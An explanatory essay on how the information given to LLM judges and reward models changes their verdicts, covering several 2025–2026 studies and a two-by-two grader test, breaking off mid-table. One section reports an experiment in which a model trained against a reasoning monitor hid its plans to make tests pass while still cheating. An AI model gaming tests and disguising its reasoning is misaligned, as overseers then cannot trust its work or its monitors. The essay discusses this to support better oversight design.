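In some AI systems, several models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer. A judge grading that answer could also read the discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested how the discussion affects the judge, separately from how it affects the answer.

A model first answered a question alone. It then saw six invented responses, attributed to named people, and answered again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges rated the second answer for truthfulness twice, once seeing only the question and the answer ("blind") and once also seeing the six responses ("informed"). Because the answer was the same both times, only the judge's reaction to the six responses could explain a systematic difference between the ratings. The experiment used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

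Seeing the responses changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, an automatic classifier estimated the probability that an answer supported a particular false claim. The average was 14% when the model had seen no responses, 9% after six correct ones and 33% after six wrong ones. When one of the six people giving wrong responses had a title such as "team leader", the average was 40%, compared with 26% without the title.

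To describe the judges' reactions, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one term for the effect of the discussion:

informed score = blind score + γ × d

Here d is +1 if all six responses were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. Each judge has its own γ. If it is positive, the judge rated the same answer higher after seeing correct responses and lower after seeing wrong ones. If it is negative, the judge did the reverse. The scores are on a log-odds scale, so e^γ gives the change in the odds of a higher rating when all six responses were correct. The results for TruthfulQA were:

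| Judge | γ | Odds of a higher rating when all six were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 | Up 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 | Down 1% |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | Down 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | Down 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 | Down 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 | Down 28% |

A researcher measuring how much bad company harms a model's answers would get different results from different judges. Compared with each judge's own blind ratings, Mistral would make the harm look larger and Gemma would make it look smaller. Averaging the judges' results wouldn't help much. The mean γ of the four small open models is 0.02, which would suggest that the discussion doesn't affect judges' scores, but it clearly affects the scores of three of the four.

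The exact values are not a reliable guide to other settings. Four of the six judges are small and fairly old, the discussions were artificial, and Qwen's γ rose to 0.26 and 0.46 on the other two benchmarks. The model also doesn't account for whether the answer being judged agreed with the six responses, so γ doesn't show whether a judge was conforming to them.

Guerra and colleagues also gave the four small judges the benchmark's correct answer, which does bear on truthfulness. This raised the average gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale. As with Kumar and colleagues' single-answer questions, some of that gain may come from word matching, but the average rating of the wrong answers also fell, from 2.32 to 1.60.

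A reference answer and a colleague's opinion can look identical in a prompt, but someone has checked that the reference is correct. That is also why a wrong reference does so much damage, as Krumdick and colleagues found. A judge of correctness shouldn't see other answers that nobody has checked, but a judge assessing the discussion itself, for instance whether one model gave in too easily, must see them. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer blind, then read the discussion and report whether its rating has changed, which is close to the forensic solution.

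### The conversation that produced the work

People often ask a model to check what it has just written in the same conversation. Its context then includes its instructions, its earlier attempts and its reasons for each choice, which may bias it toward defending them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session works better. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them under four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of the reviewer's complaints that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

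| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

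Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant (p = 0.004, corrected for three comparisons). The fresh session was not reliably better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a fresh session with the instructions (p = 0.057). An earlier version of the paper claimed more, but while reusing the data, Song found that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs, and that one run of the single same-session review had records of doubtful origin. Excluding that run left only one of the three significant results.

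Even the surviving comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. The work was in Korean, and the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean while the fresh ones wrote in English. English may have helped the fresh reviewers, since models often reason better in it. It may also have lowered their scores, because the program that matched complaints to planted errors looked for words shared with a Korean answer key. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The second same-session reviewer could also see the first review, which put it in the same position as the examiners who checked the Mayfield fingerprint. Its poor result may owe as much to seeing that review as to the rest of the conversation.

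Other evidence also suggests that the way work is presented matters. Song cites a study by Tsui that tested 14 open models on errors they could correct when the errors came from outside. When the same errors appeared in the models' own output, they failed to correct 64.5% of them on average. These models don't reason at length before they answer, so the figure may not apply to current models.

The original instructions didn't help, even though they bear on whether the work is right. A reviewer could recognise many of the planted errors without them. For example, one function for counting working days treated Saturday as a working day, and one script named the wrong company as the inventor of a technical standard. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that a reviewer could find only by reading the instructions.

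Hiding the conversation also doesn't give the reviewer evidence it lacks. Song had fresh sessions review the paper itself. The first found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that contradicted the tables, but passed the bibliography. A later session focused on the references found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries. Song's explanation is that models tend not to question citations, probably because they can't check them without outside tools.

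A fresh session is still a sensible default for a second review. It takes little compute because the reviewer reads only the finished work, and Anthropic's Outcomes grader already starts this way. The designer should then add back whatever the reviewer needs to judge correctness.

### Hiding reasoning from graders during training

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In an ordinary evaluation, the usual rule determines whether the evaluator should see this reasoning.

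When a grader's scores are used to train a model, the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader rewards. If the grader reads the model's reasoning and marks it down for looking dishonest, the model may learn to be honest, but it may also learn to write reasoning that only looks honest. This can happen even when the grader scores the current answer accurately, because training on that score changes what the model writes later.

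Developers care about this because they use the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task sometimes writes that it plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. In an experiment that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model in training whenever a monitor found such plans in its reasoning. The model largely stopped writing the plans down but kept cheating, so the monitor became much less useful.

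A developer can remove a model's direct incentive to disguise its reasoning by giving the training grader only the final answer and any working that the user will see. A separate monitor can still read the private reasoning and alert people to problems, provided that its verdicts don't become part of the reward. Even so, a model trained to write reassuring answers may carry that habit into its reasoning.

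## Hiding the original task from the evaluator

When a training grader can't see a model's private reasoning, a developer has usually hidden it on purpose, but the task is more often left out by accident. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge templates have room for the user's prompt and the answer, but not for the operator's separate instructions to the system or the tools it called. If a pipeline passes only the finished text from one step to the next, the user's prompt is lost as well.

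### The question, the requirements and the source material

An evaluator that is "blind to the task" may lack the question, the requirements or the source material, and each gap hides different errors.

Suppose the pen shop keeps its prices in a file, and the owner has told the assistant to answer in one sentence. A customer asks what ten pens cost. An evaluator without the question might accept "Eleven pens cost £26.40", which matches the price file but doesn't answer the customer's question. An evaluator without the owner's instruction would accept a correct answer that is a page long. An evaluator without the price file can't check where the discount starts, so it may accept £24.

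A condition such as "20% off orders of more than ten" might appear in the customer's message, the owner's instructions or the price file. A template that includes "the prompt" may therefore still leave out the condition, so the designer has to trace each condition to where the system found it.

Kumar and colleagues compared "blind" and "informed" judges on seven public datasets. What the blind judge lacked varied from one to the next:

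| Dataset | Outputs | What the blind judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Factual claims | The source document |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data | The source passages and, except in a separate test, the question |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The sentence in the original language |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies and summaries | The supporting text, though it saw the question or the dialogue so far |
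| IFEval | Responses to instructions with checkable requirements | The instruction, though it saw a list of possible kinds of requirement |
| GSM8K | Worked solutions to arithmetic problems | The problem |

On GSM8K, which appears only in an experiment on repairing answers, the judge saw none of the task. On HaluEval questions, it lacked only the source material, which is closer to the situation of a deployed judge that sees the user's prompt but not the documents the system retrieved. A result from one row doesn't automatically apply to another.

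### The limit on any task-blind evaluator

An output can be right for one task and wrong for another, as with the two pen shops, whose discounts start at eleven pens and at ten. A task-blind evaluator's verdict depends only on the output, so it has to be the same for both tasks and is therefore wrong for one of them. This is true however the evaluator reaches its verdict, so it applies to people, programs and every future model.

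Suppose an evaluator receives the £24 answer many times, from both shops, and the text is correct 60% of the time. If the evaluator accepts it with probability q, then:

accuracy = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A task-blind evaluator is most accurate when q is 1, meaning it accepts the text every time. Its accuracy is then 60%, but it misses every wrong instance. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the chance level, for every value of q. An evaluator that sees the task can be right every time.

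Most test sets contain many different texts, and some of them reveal more than others. The best possible accuracy is then an average over the texts:

best accuracy = Σ P(y) × max(p_y, 1 − p_y)

Here P(y) is the share of outputs that consist of the text y, and p_y is the share of those that are correct. If half the outputs can be judged with certainty from their text alone, and the other half are like the £24 answer, the limit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. A task-blind evaluator can therefore score fairly well on a test set even though it can't tell right from wrong when an output's correctness depends on the task.

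If an output restates its task, an evaluator that can't see the original can check the answer against the restatement. For example, if the answer begins "The discount applies to orders of more than ten, so ten pens qualify", the evaluator can see the contradiction. But the system under evaluation writes the restatement, and it may have misread the task. If it wrote "The discount applies to orders of ten or more" instead, the answer would be consistent with the restatement but wrong.

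Kumar and colleagues adapt a 1970 theorem about control systems by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to state precisely what information an evaluator needs. It must be able to tell two situations apart whenever some output deserves different verdicts in them, and it can ignore all other differences. To check the price of ten pens, for example, it needs the unit price, the discount and the discount's threshold, but not the shop's opening hours.

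In one experiment on 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, versus 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per faultless answer, enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance. Removing only those sentences from the source nearly tripled the false alarms. A designer who is short of space can therefore shorten the source considerably, provided the selection keeps the sentences relevant to each claim.

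### The same judge with and without the material

The limit shows that blinding can ruin a verdict, but not how often this happens with real outputs. To measure that, Kumar and colleagues kept the judge, its settings and nearly all of its prompt the same, and changed only whether the prompt included the material that blinding removes. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each item three times. They repeated some comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

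LLM-AggreFact gives the cleanest comparison, because each claim has a human label and the judge only has to decide whether a document supports the claim. On the 1,100 claims, three judges reached balanced accuracies of 0.775 to 0.795 with the documents and 0.565 to 0.587 without them. Removing the documents also raised the share of supported claims wrongly flagged as unsupported from 15% to 43%. The documents helped on all eleven of the smaller datasets that supplied the claims.

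A better judge did little to make up for missing documents. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without documents it scored only 0.012 higher. Giving Gemini the documents raised its score by about 0.22. On RAGTruth, under the dataset's own scoring method, Opus without the sources had an F1 of 0.217, below Gemini's 0.336 with them.

Some evidence suggests that greater knowledge helps. When complaints were matched to errors more leniently, Opus found 79% of RAGTruth's marked errors without the sources, and the other two judges found about 61%. But all three also flagged between 73% and 80% of the text in faultless answers, so a reader would have had trouble picking out the valid complaints. Three judges are also too few to show what a much stronger model could do. The limit argument already shows that even a stronger model could not check private facts,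 such as a shop's discount policy, without the sources.

On FRANK's news summaries, the only harm from hiding the article was an increase in false alarms. The judge flagged 80% of correct sentences without the article, compared with 31% when it had the article. It also flagged more of the faulty sentences without the article, 93% compared with 84%, so a team that tested it only on faulty summaries would conclude that hiding the article improves it.

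Part of that 80% comes from how the test was run. The prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, and on FRANK a complaint counted if the judge made it in any of the three runs. This rule raises false alarms for both versions of the judge, but more for the blind one, which complains more often. A single run would probably have produced a lower figure. The LLM-AggreFact figures don't have this problem because they use the majority result across runs.

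An evaluator can miss violations of requirements it hasn't seen. A 250-word response doesn't look faulty to a reader who doesn't know that the user asked for 300. IFEval's instructions contain conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. In 1,080 responses, the judge found 77.9% of the violations when it saw the instruction and 37.5% when it saw only a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply.

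Blinding caused mainly false alarms on FRANK and many misses on IFEval. A likely reason is that when the judge has no evidence, almost any specific statement in a news summary is open to doubt, while a clear response gives no particular sign of being too short. A designer therefore can't correct for a missing source or instruction just by making the judge stricter or more lenient.

### Where the source made little difference, or did harm

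Showing the judge the source didn't always help. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogue replies, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents, where the judge seemed unable to use the source. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

When the judge could see the English original, it found fewer errors in translations, by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the original led the judge to focus on whether the translation kept the meaning, and less on faults in the German or Russian. They tested this with only one family of judges.

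These exceptions are partly predictable. Before scoring, the researchers sorted 49 categories of error from four datasets by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the output. Access to the missing material lowered the share of errors found by 10 percentage points on average when all the evidence was in the output, as with a grammatical error, and raised it by 21 points when all the evidence was outside. The rank correlation between how much of the evidence lay outside the output and the gain from access was 0.65. It falls to 0.58 without the German and Russian translations, so the overall pattern depends somewhat on these two cases, which show it most strikingly.

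An internal consistency check can't replace the source either. When the blind judge had a tool that looked for contradictions within the output, its false alarms on RAGTruth fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per faultless answer, but the share of errors it found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of the answers with errors contradicted their sources without contradicting themselves.

### When hiding the question helped

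The strangest result comes from HaluEval's questions, where each item pairs a correct answer with an invented one. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that a judge without the source would do worse if it also lost the question. It did better, by 0.145:

| What the judge saw | Correct answers flagged | Invented answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 20% | 78% | 0.790 |
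| The answer and the question | 54% | 83% | 0.645 |
| The answer, the question and the supporting text | 15% | 85% | 0.852 |

(The 78% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

They argue that the question prompts the judge to generate its own answer, which it then uses as a reference. If the judge's own answer for a film's release year is 1987, it will reject the correct answer, 1989. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges did poorly on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. But the prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the question.

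It is also odd that a judge could reach 0.790 from the answers alone. An answer of "1989" is right for some questions and wrong for others, so under the limit argument a task-blind judge should score at chance on it. The answers must have contained other clues. Some may have contained claims that the judge knew were false. The invented answers may also have differed in style, for example by being longer or more detailed. A judge that relied on such a difference would do well on this dataset but fail on real errors that looked different.

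On RAGTruth's questions, showing the evaluator the question without the source made hardly any difference. The share of errors found fell from 64.1% to 61.5%, and false alarms rose from 14.0 to 15.0 per faultless answer. That isn't surprising, because RAGTruth's annotators marked claims that the source contradicted or didn't support, and a user's question can't support a claim. The question would matter far more in a test where outputs were accurate but answered the wrong question.

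None of this justifies hiding the question from a judge of correctness. The best result in the table came from showing both the question and the supporting text. If that text is unavailable, a designer could test the judge with and without the question on a labelled sample, using the same wording for both.

### How much weight these experiments can bear

Kumar and both co-authors work for the company Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before most of the experiments, but stored them in a private repository with no independent record of the dates, so readers can't confirm which predictions came before the experiments. Some data already existed when they wrote the predictions, including an earlier run on FRANK with and without the articles.

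The predictions contained 83 separate clauses, and the researchers tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the numerical target, though 50 went in the predicted direction. That is a poor record for the theory behind them, especially for its attempts to use information theory to predict how much a judge would gain on an individual item. It is less damaging to the main comparison, because the clauses about judges with and without the LLM-AggreFact documents all met their targets.

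Some results also depend on how the researchers matched a judge's written complaints to the errors that human annotators had marked. On a larger RAGTruth sample, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors caught from 65% to 91% under a lenient matching method, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a strict one. The strict method counts an error as caught whenever the judge quotes text that overlaps with it, so a judge that quotes most of an answer scores very well. The lenient method uses a small language model to decide whether the complaint identifies the error, which is more sensible but adds another judge that can make mistakes. In a later check, a second model agreed with at least 92% of the small model's RAGTruth decisions, but no person reviewed them.

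The LLM-AggreFact and IFEval results need no matching, and they are the best evidence here that hiding sources and requirements does serious harm. The size of the effect on other sets of outputs is much less certain, as the small gains on dialogue and long summaries show.

### Reward models that score mathematics without the question

Reward models seem at first to contradict this. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that several reward models could choose good solutions to mathematics problems almost as well without the problems as with them.

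The researchers, from Salesforce, define the ideal reward for a solution y to a question x as a probability:

r(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)

A reward model learns to estimate this from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Without x, it can only estimate how often a solution with that text is correct across the questions that might have produced it. For the £24 answer, that would be 0.6 in both shops.

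In the first experiment, a small mathematics model wrote 32 solutions to each question in four sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad questions. A reward model scored each solution normally and then again with altered input, and the researchers measured how much the score changed. Removing the question generally changed scores the least. Attaching a question from a different solution changed them more, and keeping the question but replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially in school arithmetic.

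Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. The second claim is too strong, because a wrong question did more harm than a missing one. The results suggest that the model does compare the question with the solution, but can infer most of what it needs from the solution when the question is missing. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' judge raised 20.9 false alarms per faultless answer when given another item's source, and 12.4 when given no source.

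The second experiment tested selection. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets:

| Reward model | N | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Another problem's question |
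|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores the whole solution | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The top row contains the paper's best-known comparison, 66.5 with the question and 66.1 without it. The model that wrote the solutions was already good at these problems, and choosing among 16 of them added only 2.1 points. Removing the question lost 0.4 of those points, or about a fifth. A larger Skywork reward model scored 67.4 with the question and 67.2 without it.

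The Llama rows are a better test because the solutions came from a much weaker model and selection helped a great deal. In these rows, removing the question eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 points the whole-solution model gained from selection (29%) and 1.9 of the 8.2 points the step-by-step model gained (23%). Attaching another problem's question made selection slightly worse than not selecting.

Xu and colleagues also removed half of the solution's steps, and argue that the steps matter more than the question. This holds for the smaller Skywork model, which fell to 65.5 without the first half of the steps and 64.6 without the second, but not for the Llama model that scores whole solutions. The Llama model fell to 32.2 without the first half and 32.6 without the second, about the same as without the question.

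The paper gives no confidence intervals for these percentages, and some of the differences are probably noise. On one set of 500 problems, the smaller Skywork model selected better without the question, 86.0% against 85.4%, a difference of three problems. The figures show that these reward models kept most of their usefulness for selection without the question, but not that the question was unnecessary.

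### Why a ranking can survive when the score verifies nothing

In best-of-N selection, all the candidates answer the same question. The reward model only has to rank a correct one first, which doesn't require determining whether any of them is correct. Differences in the text may be enough for that ranking.

Suppose a model writes three answers to the pens task. The first reaches £30 with sound working, the second reaches £33 because of a multiplication error, and the third breaks off halfway. A task-blind scorer might give them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which selects the correct answer. If the first answer is replaced with the £24 one, whose arithmetic is also sound, the scores might be the same, but the selected answer is now wrong. The ranking worked the first time because the best-looking answer was also based on the correct reading of the discount condition, which the score of 0.9 does not show.

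Selection without the question should therefore work best when most errors in the candidate solutions are in the working. It should work less well when many solutions rest on a misreading of the question, because those solutions can still be coherent. Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since removing the question hurt selection more among the weaker model's solutions. However, the reward models also differed, so this isn't a clean test.

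Rankings also ignore any change that affects every candidate equally. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the change as:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Here c(x) is an amount that depends only on the prompt. If hiding a question lowers the score of every solution to it by 0.2, their order stays the same. But a pass mark of 0.7 will now reject solutions that it used to accept, and a solution to one question may now score below a worse solution to another. In practice, hiding the question won't shift every score by the same amount, but the closer it comes to doing so, the better it preserves the ranking.

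Modrzejewski and Radzikowski demonstrate the difference on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used 378 prompts with four responses each, and had reward models choose the best 30% of all the responses. They then subtracted from each score the average score that the same model gave to other responses to that prompt. This left the order of the four responses to each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the chosen responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points across six reward models. It fell by 0.10 points when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge and by 0.22 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Selecting by the six reward models' original scores gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, while random selection would have given 2.83, so the larger drops removed most of the benefit of selecting.

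A test that only compares responses to the same prompt would show no change. Confirming that their ranking is stable after hiding the task checks only the part of the score that was least likely to change.

This also explains how Xu and colleagues' results can be consistent with those of Kumar and colleagues. Xu's reward models compared solutions to the same problem, whereas Kumar's judges had to give a separate verdict on each claim or response, and hiding the task does much more harm to separate verdicts than to comparisons.

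### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the best-of-N experiment with the question removed on mathematics reward models from 2026. The closest recent evidence also comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The responses stayed the same, but the scorer no longer had the prompts they answered.

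They averaged the scores and the human ratings for each prompt, then measured the correlation between the two sets of averages. With the original prompts, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. With the fixed instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores contained almost no information about which prompts had received helpful responses.

The original correlations are somewhat inflated, because the scores and ratings covered the same responses and only one person had rated each response. When the researchers compared scores for one half of a prompt's responses with ratings for the other half, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31, compared with 0.38 for human ratings alone. The fixed instruction may also have been unfamiliar input for the reward models. The fall is still large, and it occurred in the kind of comparison that is most vulnerable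 under the theory.

With the original prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 60% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores and 55% of the variation in Claude Haiku 5.5's. The rest was among responses to the same prompt. Those shares changed by less than six percentage points under the fixed instruction, so a developer who looked only at the spread of the scores could easily have missed that the prompts were gone.

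The experiment doesn't show whether newer reward models would still pick correct mathematical solutions without the question. A stronger model might reconstruct the question more accurately from a solution. It might also rely more on the question, and so lose more accuracy without it. A new experiment would need solutions based on a misreading of the problem as well as solutions with mistakes in the working.

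### When a task-blind score is legitimate

Hiding the original task from the evaluator is legitimate when the output and the evaluator's instructions contain everything relevant to the verdict. In practice, most such cases are quality grading.

Prose is the simplest example, as the high mark for the £24 answer's clarity showed. Hiding the task may even protect such a score, because an evaluator that notices a wrong price might also mark down the writing. But some standards for prose depend on the reader. A paragraph that suits an accountant may be useless to a ten-year-old, so if the task specified an audience, the rubric must too.

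An evaluator can also fairly judge internal consistency from the output alone. A contradiction is good evidence of a fault, but finding none is weak evidence that the text is right, since Kumar and colleagues' blind judge missed most errors once it relied on a consistency check.

Hiding the task is part of testing whether a text can stand alone. A colleague who opens a handover note next month won't have the conversation that led to it. An evaluator that has read the conversation may fill in missing facts without noticing, just as the author did. An evaluator that sees only the note is in the colleague's position, and can report which terms it didn't understand and what it thinks the note asks the reader to do. This test doesn't measure correctness. "Ten pens cost £24 after the discount" passes because it is clear on its own, even though the correct answer is £30. A bare "£30" fails because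 the reader can't tell what it refers to.

An evaluator that can't see the task can't validly score correctness when the same output could be right for one task and wrong for another. It also can't validly score relevance, completeness or compliance with instructions, because each of these compares the output with the task. To judge faithfulness to a source, the evaluator needs the source, even if it has the question.

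When the task is hidden from the evaluator, a designer can sometimes compensate with a rubric line such as "gives the total as £30", but the evaluator still can't see any condition that the rubric leaves out.

Choosing among several answers to the same question is a borderline use of task-blind ranking. The ranking may pick better answers than chance would, and using it is reasonable if a trial on labelled answers shows that it does. The trial should include fluent answers based on a misreading of the question, since an evaluator that can't see the task can't detect the misreading. The winning answer still needs a separate check against the task before anyone treats it as correct.

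## Testing by experiment what a score responds to

A grader's prompt usually shows whether the grader verifies or scores quality, but a commercial product's prompt may be secret, and a model may not follow its prompt. In either case, a designer can find out by changing one thing in the grader's input, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores before and after.

The experiment needs a set of tasks, each with one output known to be correct and one known to be wrong. It also helps to score some unchanged items twice, because a language model's scores vary a little from run to run and a real effect has to be larger than that variation.

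### Five changes to try

For each change applied to the pens task, the table compares an evaluator that only checks the price with one that only scores the prose.

| Change | Pens example | Verifier | Prose grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | The grader sees only the answer | Can no longer tell £30 from £24 | No change |
| Attach another item's task | The £30 answer appears under a question about train times | Score falls | No change |
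| Change one detail of the task so that the output becomes wrong | The discount now starts at ten pens | The £30 answer fails | No change |
| Corrupt the conclusion and keep the prose | £30 becomes £24 | Score falls | No change |
| Rewrite the prose and keep the conclusion | Tidy working becomes a clumsy sentence that still ends in £30 | No change | Score falls |

Real graders rarely fit either column exactly, and each change can mislead.

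Removing the task may not change a good verifier's scores if it has a reference answer, but it may change a quality grader's scores a lot, because the grader can't judge completeness without knowing what the user asked for. The average score can hide this effect. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, if the correct ones drop from 9 to 7 and the wrong ones rise from 5 to 7, the average stays at 7 even though the grader can no longer tell them apart. The designer should therefore look at the gap between the scores of correct and wrong outputs.

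A fall in the score after another item's task is attached shows that the grader reads the task, but it may be judging only relevance. It can tell, without checking any prices, that an answer about pens doesn't belong under a question about trains. The designer should also make sure that the two tasks have different answers, since "yes" or "30" could be right for both.

Changing one detail is usually the most informative test because the topic stays the same. If the discount is changed to start at ten pens, the right answer becomes £24 instead of £30, so a verifier's verdicts on the two answers should swap. Testing both answers helps detect a grader that marks everything down after an edit. An edit that doesn't affect the price, such as renaming the shop, should not change either score.

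This test can go wrong in two ways. If the output quotes the original condition, the grader can detect the difference in wording without working out the price. If the grader has a reference answer, the designer has to update it along with the task. Otherwise the old answer contradicts the new task, and the result shows only which one the grader follows.

Corrupting the conclusion can accidentally introduce a second fault. "10 × 3 = 30, so they cost £24" contradicts itself, and a task-blind evaluator could catch that. The error should instead run through the working, as it does in the original £24 answer, which starts by claiming that ten pens qualify for the discount. The wrong figure should also be plausible, because anyone would question a price of £3,000 for ten pens.

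Rewriting can change the content, especially if a language model does it, so someone has to check that the conclusion and the reasons for it survived. The model may also leave traces of its own style. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accounted for these traces when testing whether reward models favour long answers. A model lengthened each response and then shortened the lengthened version, so it had rewritten both of the texts being compared. On the most natural reading of the results, an ordinary reward model preferred the longer version about three times in four, although the content was meant to be the same.

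Another check is to submit answers that can't be right. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges trivia questions with their reference answers, and always submitted "Yes" or "Sure" as the response to mark. Some judges accepted many of these, including Llama 2 70B, which had agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. Some judges also rejected responses that copied a reference answer word for word. These models are old, and stronger judges of the time did better, but the check takes only a few minutes.

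### Partial-input baselines and their limits

Well before language models became common as judges, researchers tested datasets by removing part of the input. In natural language inference, a system takes two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and classifies the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. The premise "A boy smiles at the camera" contradicts the hypothesis "A boy is crying", but nobody should be able to work that out from the hypothesis alone.

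In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), researchers trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. On six of ten datasets, it did significantly better than a program that always gave the most common label. The wording and grammar of the hypotheses contained clues to the labels. One likely source is the paid workers who write such sentences, since they may use the same few words whenever they need a contradiction.

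A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of the input. If it does well, other models could also score well on the dataset without doing the intended task. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model in training to make another model rely less on clues in the hypothesis alone.

The labelled outputs used to test a grader can have the same problem, as HaluEval's invented answers probably did. Removing the task from such a test may barely reduce the accuracy even of a grader that normally relies on the task. A designer can check for this in advance by training a simple classifier to separate the correct outputs from the wrong ones without seeing the tasks. If the classifier succeeds, the set needs wrong answers that are harder to identify from the output alone.

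A dataset can be flawed even when a partial-input baseline fails on it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). A model that sees only the hypotheses can't beat chance, because every hypothesis appears once with each label. A model that sees both parts gets everything right by copying the premise, without comparing it to the hypothesis.

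Someone could detect that trick by training a model on the premises alone, so they built a second version in which neither sentence alone revealed the label. They added one code word to each sentence, and the pair of words determined the label. For example, A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant entailment, while A and F meant contradiction.

A milder form of this occurs in real data. On SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier that was right 88.3% of the time with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, so with that one word the classifier got right 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one of these, the word was "camera" and the hypothesis said that a young boy was crying. "Camera" doesn't contradict "crying", but in the most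 similar training examples a child was smiling at a camera and the label was "contradiction".

The equivalent mistake with a grader is to remove the task, see the grader's accuracy fall to chance, and conclude that it normally reads the task properly. It may only have been checking that the number of pens in the answer also appeared in the task. Changing the discount threshold would expose this, because such a grader's scores would stay the same.

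The opposite mistake is to assume that a grader uses a clue because the outputs contain it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with asking in 2022 whether inference models use such clues, and with testing this on edited examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same kind of test to judges that look for the point where an AI system's work went wrong. The researchers move one clue in the record of the work and leave the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the clue. They also measure accuracy, because moving a clue can make a judge less accurate without shifting its answers to the clue's new position.

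### A two-by-two example

Corrupting the conclusion and rewriting the prose work well together. For each task, the designer prepares four answers, which are correct and polished, correct and plain, wrong and polished, and wrong and plain. All the scores in this example are invented. A grader that can't see the tasks gives these averages out of ten:

| Without the task | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
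| Correct | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Wrong | 7.9 | 6.2 |

To find what correctness is worth, compare the rows within each column and average the two differences. For polish, compare the columns within each row:

correctness = ((8.6 − 7.9) + (6.9 − 6.2)) / 2 = 0.7

polish = ((8.6 − 6.9) + (7.9 − 6.2)) / 2 = 1.7

Polish raises the score more than twice as much as correctness does. With a pass mark of 7, this grader would, on average, pass the polished wrong answers and fail the plain correct ones.

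The designer then shows the same grader the tasks and changes nothing else:

| With the task | Polished | Plain |
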